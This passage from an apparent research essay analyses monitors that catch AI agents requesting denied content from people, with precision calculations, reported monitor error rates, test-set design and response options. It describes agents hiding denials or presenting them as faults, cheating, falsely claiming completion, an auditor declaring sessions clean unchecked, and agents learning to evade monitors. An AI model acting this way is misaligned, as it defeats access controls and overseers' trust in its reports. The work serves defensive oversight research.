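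Operators can also limit how many messages a language model reads. ClawSentry settles most cases with fixed rules and sends only the uncertain ones to a model. In one set of tests with 8,310 events, 1,036 went to a quick model review and 114 to a deeper one, so there were 13.8% as many model reviews as events. Wang and colleagues did this to save money and to limit the model's exposure to attacks, but it would also keep many private messages away from the company that runs the model. A larger share of emails would probably need model review, because fixed rules handle emails less well than commands.

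Checking an agent's requests is much less intrusive than checking people's replies, because the monitor reads only what the agent wrote. It seems reasonable to check every request against the denial record, and to read replies only where a leak would do serious harm, such as with medical files. Either way, staff should know that a monitor may read what they send to an agent, because a clerk answering what looks like a colleague's email has no reason to expect it.

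## How often will the monitor be wrong, and what should it do when it fires?

A monitor can judge nearly every message correctly and still raise mostly false alerts, because improper requests are rare. Recall is the share of improper requests that the monitor flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of all other messages that it flags, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct.

Precision depends on what the monitor reads as well as how good it is. If a share p of the messages are improper requests, and the monitor has recall R and false-alarm rate F, then

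precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a month and send a million messages. The host denies something in 2,000 sessions. In 400 of those, the agent then makes a related request, and 20 of the 400 requests are improper. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| What the monitor reads | Improper requests | Other messages | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
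|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 related requests | 20 | 380 | 18 | 19 | 49% |
| All million messages | 20 | 999,980 | 18 | About 50,000 | 0.04% |

One person can easily read 37 alerts a month, but nobody will read 50,000 to find 18 real cases. To reach the same precision on all million messages, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 50,000. Using the denial record to pick out the 400 requests first is much easier.

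That first step can also fail. If it finds only 16 of the 20 improper requests, the monitor will flag about 14 of them, and overall recall will fall from 90% to 72%. An operator should therefore measure the two steps together.

### Measured error rates

Nobody seems to have published error rates for a monitor that detects requests for denied content. The closest figures are for language models that judge other kinds of agent behaviour, and those figures vary widely.

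*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested whether models could find the exact commands an agent used to cheat, using 169 records of real agent sessions with cheating inserted. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 score of 0.65. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the cheating commands on average, but only 55% of the commands it flagged were cheating.

Anthropic's figures for the model that checks Claude Code's actions look much better. According to the website gu-log (2026), the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and the full system wrongly flagged only 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of real overeager actions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. There were only 52 of those actions, so 17% is about nine misses. At the full system's rates, the monitor in the example would raise about 17 true alerts and one or two false ones on the 400 requests, but it would raise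 4,000 false alerts on a million messages.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which the same system did far worse. The test covered 128 scenarios about routine chores, such as deleting old branches and restarting services, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The system missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and wrongly stopped 22 of the other 111 (20%). Some actions never reached the last tier of checks, but among those that did, it still missed 70%. This is a second-hand report of a test in which a language model did much of the labelling, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that an error rate from one kind of work will hold for another.

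Recall can also look good when a monitor can't tell faulty sessions from correct ones. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk with 100 correct sessions and 300 sessions that each had one inserted fault. A small model flagged 99% of the faulty sessions, but also all 100 correct ones. A larger model read only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34% to 76% of the sessions, depending on the type. It couldn't have detected these faults, because the text it read was identical in the correct version of each session.

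Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the correct versions from the flag rate on the faulty ones. The difference was zero for the larger model on those four types of fault. When the same model could read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 correct sessions. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate still extends to 3.6%. If 5% of real sessions contained a fault, its precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

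### Alerts about a different problem

An alert counted as false in a test sometimes identifies a real problem that the test didn't cover. Ma and colleagues gave an auditing agent 100 records from five simulated workflows. Each workflow tested for one particular failure, and 44 of the records contained the failure being tested for. The auditor, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found all 44 failures but also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 records. If all 33 reports were errors, its false-alarm rate would be 59%.

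That would be too harsh, because the 56 records were free only of the one failure the researchers had defined in advance, while the auditor could report anything. In one of them, an agent told a customer that their account had a priority-support flag, though nobody had set one. In another, an outdated summary led an agent to ask for an approval it already had.

It is less clear how many of the 33 were real problems, because the researchers published their reading of only four. A second model, GPT-5 mini, reviewed the 37 findings on these records (some had more than one) and supported all of them. But it also supported all 73 findings from two other versions of the auditor, so it may have been lenient. In a later set of records, the researchers read 30 extra findings and judged that 28 described real problems. The true false-alarm rate is probably well below 59%, but the researchers were assessing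 their own system, and nobody has measured the rate independently.

An operator testing a monitor for requests for denied content should count alerts about other problems separately. An alert about a false promise to a customer is useful to somebody, but it takes up the time of the person looking for agents that request salary data.

The auditor's findings were much easier to check because its report format required it to cite the step, the participants and the exact words behind each one. A program could trace the citations for 80 of its 81 findings, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model had only a short free-text prompt. An alert about denied content should likewise quote the message and identify the entry in the denial record, so that a reviewer can check it within a minute.

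A lack of alerts can also mislead. An auditor running on Grok 4.20 found only 18 of the 44 failures. According to its records, it often declared a session clean before its inspection commands had returned any output.

### Tests by national institutes

Two joint tests by national AI safety institutes compared language model judges with people. In one, reported in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues), the Korean and Singaporean institutes gave agents 12 ordinary tasks, such as welcoming new employees and handling refunds. The judge answered narrow yes/no questions about each session, such as whether any email contained an API key. People then checked a tenth of the sessions.

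The judge agreed with them on 99.3% of the questions in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The three disagreements in Singapore's runs, out of 408 questions, affected one session in twelve because each session had about eleven questions.

These figures probably make the judge look better than it is. The agents did most things correctly, so a judge that always gave the favourable answer would also have agreed with people most of the time. We therefore can't tell from the figures what share of the leaks the judge found.

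Some disagreements were about what counts as safe. One agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing sensitive data, but it read only their titles. The judge credited it with protecting the data, but the human reviewer said the test hadn't taken place because the agent never saw anything it needed to protect. An operator could make the same mistake by concluding that an agent handles denials well when the host has never denied it anything.

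Judges did worse in an exercise covering nine languages. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) reports that one judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and another in 23% to 41%. The judges were mostly too lenient. They had to give each session a single verdict, such as "partial execution of harmful activity", which leaves more room for interpretation than a question about API keys. The models and tasks also differed from those in the other test, so the type of question may explain only part of the gap.

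When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification, people marked this as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. A judge might similarly excuse an improper email to payroll because the agent also asked its user a polite question. It seems safer to have the monitor answer separate questions about what the message requests, whether it mentions the denial, and whether each of its claims is true.

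### What a fair test would contain

A fair test set needs records that differ only in what happened before the message. Suppose the budgeting agent writes one of three messages to the head of HR, who is allowed to release the salaries. The table shows the right verdict for each message after a denial, after a fault, and in a session where nothing failed and the agent is allowed to read the file.

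| Message | After a denial | After a fault | After no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent: "Company policy denies me the engineering salary file. May I have the figures?" | No alert | No alert, though the agent has misread the fault | No alert, though the claim is wrong |
| Silent: "Could you send me the engineering salary file?" | Alert: omits the denial | No alert | No alert |
| False: "The link to the engineering salary file is broken. Could you send me a copy?" | Alert: presents the denial as a fault | No alert: the claim is true | No alert, though the claim is wrong |

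Only two of the nine cases call for an alert about denied content, and no message-level monitor can get all nine right.

Mohammadi's subtraction works here too. For the silent and false messages, the score would be

D = P(alert | message after a denial) − P(alert | same message after a fault).

A perfect monitor scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the session scores zero, whatever its recall. The guard model tested by Lian and colleagues checked tool calls instead of messages. It would score 2 points, because it blocked calls almost as often after faults as after denials.

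A crude monitor can look surprisingly good when it isn't tested on matched records. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether agents could judge when to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. A simple keyword rule, written with knowledge of the test, agreed with human labels more often than eight of the ten models. But the rule changed its answer in only nine of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action.

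Each record should also state the company's rule, because a test without written rules would partly measure whether the monitor shares the annotators' opinions. Pochampally's scenarios mostly left people to judge for themselves what the user had permitted, and the three annotators agreed unanimously on only 79 of 156. When Pochampally wrote the rules down, the three models tested made almost no mistakes.

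The test set also has to be large. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, an operator would need to test about 3,700 harmless records and get no false alarms. Many of these records should be about salaries, since emails about unrelated topics such as lunch are easy to classify correctly.

No public test set seems to combine all of this, though several have useful parts:

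- *DelegationBench* is public and separates requests for permission from requests for facts, but it doesn't vary whether a system has already denied the agent something.
- Lian and colleagues present the same failure as a denial or a fault and plan to release their scenarios, but these involve switching tools, not writing to people.
- Mohammadi's support desk is public and pairs each faulty session with a correct one.
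- *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) takes tasks from an existing benchmark and gives the necessary knowledge and authority to different simulated people, whom the agent has to approach.

The last of these may be the best starting point, because its agents already have to ask people for things. Researchers would need to add cases where the system denies an agent information, and a payroll clerk who can read the salaries but is not allowed to share them.

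### Choosing a response

When the monitor raises an alert, the host can do more than block the message or let it through. The options differ in cost and in who decides.

| Response | Who decides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the message with a notice of the denial | The addressee | The addressee may send the content anyway |
| Redirect it to someone with authority to release | That person | Their time, and a delay |
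| Hold it for approval | A reviewer | A delay, and reviewers who stop reading carefully |
| Pause the session | The operator or user | All of the agent's work stops |
| Log it for later review | Nobody, until afterwards | Any leak has already happened |

A notice is the least disruptive way to deal with an omission. The host could add, "The system denied this agent the engineering salary file on Monday. The head of HR can lift the denial." If the request was proper and the alert was false, the addressee only gets some extra information that is true. The host should leave the notice out if the addressee isn't allowed to know that the file exists.

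When the addressee has no authority to release the content, redirecting the message to the head of HR is better than adding a notice, since a busy clerk may send the content anyway. It is less clear how well a notice would work on another agent. In Ma and colleagues' simulated company, no specialist agent asked what the requester was allowed to see, but none leaked restricted information in a small test where each request had to include those permissions.

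Holding a message makes more sense when the agent has told a false story, because the host may not know enough to correct it. The earlier example gives a rough idea of when this is worth the delay. Let h be the harm from one improper release and c the cost of delaying one proper request. If the reviewer stops every improper request, holding all flagged messages pays off when

18h > 19c.

So the harm only has to be slightly worse than a delay. If the monitor read all million messages, the harm would have to be about 2,800 times worse.

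But reviewers don't stop every improper request. The website Hyrax reports a test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands by a coding agent (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 (89%). The share people caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 13.6%, a reviewer would stop two or three of the 18 improper requests. The head of HR would probably judge a request for salaries better than a developer judges an obscure command, but nobody seems to have tested this.

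How the host presents a decision may affect how carefully people review it. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans more carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 63.6% of surveyed software practitioners said they check unexpected permission requests more carefully. Both findings suggest sending reviewers a few cases, each stating what the agent wants, what the host denied and why.

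Each case should also require only one decision. In Pochampally's tests, a plain "yes" settled 97.5% of simple permission questions but worked far less reliably when the agent's question combined several things. "Could you paste in the figures, or arrange access for me?" is a question of that kind.

Pausing the session, as OpenAI's monitor can do, stops everything else the agent is working on. It is most useful when the agent keeps trying after a denial, since holding one message wouldn't prevent the next attempt.

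Logging suits less sensitive content and new monitors whose error rates the operator doesn't know yet. But reviewers rarely have time to read the whole log. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that wrongly claimed to have finished a task. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these claims as the best language model judge. An operator with enough labelled alerts could try training a similar classifier to decide which new alerts to read first.

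### Could a monitor discourage honest requests?

Training agents to avoid a monitor's alerts may teach them to stop making requests. A crude monitor can flag an agent for writing "company policy denies me this file" but miss one that tries another tool without sending a message. In the example, the monitor flags 18 improper requests and 19 proper ones, so if a developer trained the agent to avoid alerts, more than half of the penalties would be for proper requests.

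Discouraging agents from asking questions would be a serious problem, because they already ask less than they should. Every model that Pochampally tested stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate was 47.5% when judging and 4.2% when acting. In AuthorizationBench, a test that Pochampally also cites, agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they had asked the user first. Perhaps careful models are just more likely both to ask and to stay within their authority, but if asking itself prevents overreach, discouraging it would make agents less safe.

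The operator can make an honest request the easiest way to get an answer. If a request mentions the denial and goes to someone with authority to release the information, it should go through without an alert or a delay. If the agent leaves out the denial, the host adds a notice of it, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it. Agents also need something acceptable to do when nobody will release the information. In the "Skip" mode of *AC4A*, for example, the agent suggests a workaround that avoids the denied resource or asks the user how to proceed.

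This answers the objection fairly well for an agent that doesn't learn from the alerts. The objection is harder to answer when alerts are used in training, because a model penalised for them could learn to write requests that the monitor doesn't recognise. A developer could keep the alerts out of training, or reward transparent requests and check the result with a separate monitor that training never uses.

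The operator can also watch for the problem directly. In the example, agents made a related request in 400 of the 2,000 sessions with a denial. If that number fell to 200 after the company introduced the monitor, while tasks and denials stayed similar, some agents might have stopped asking. The operator should then check their tool calls after each denial to see what they do instead.
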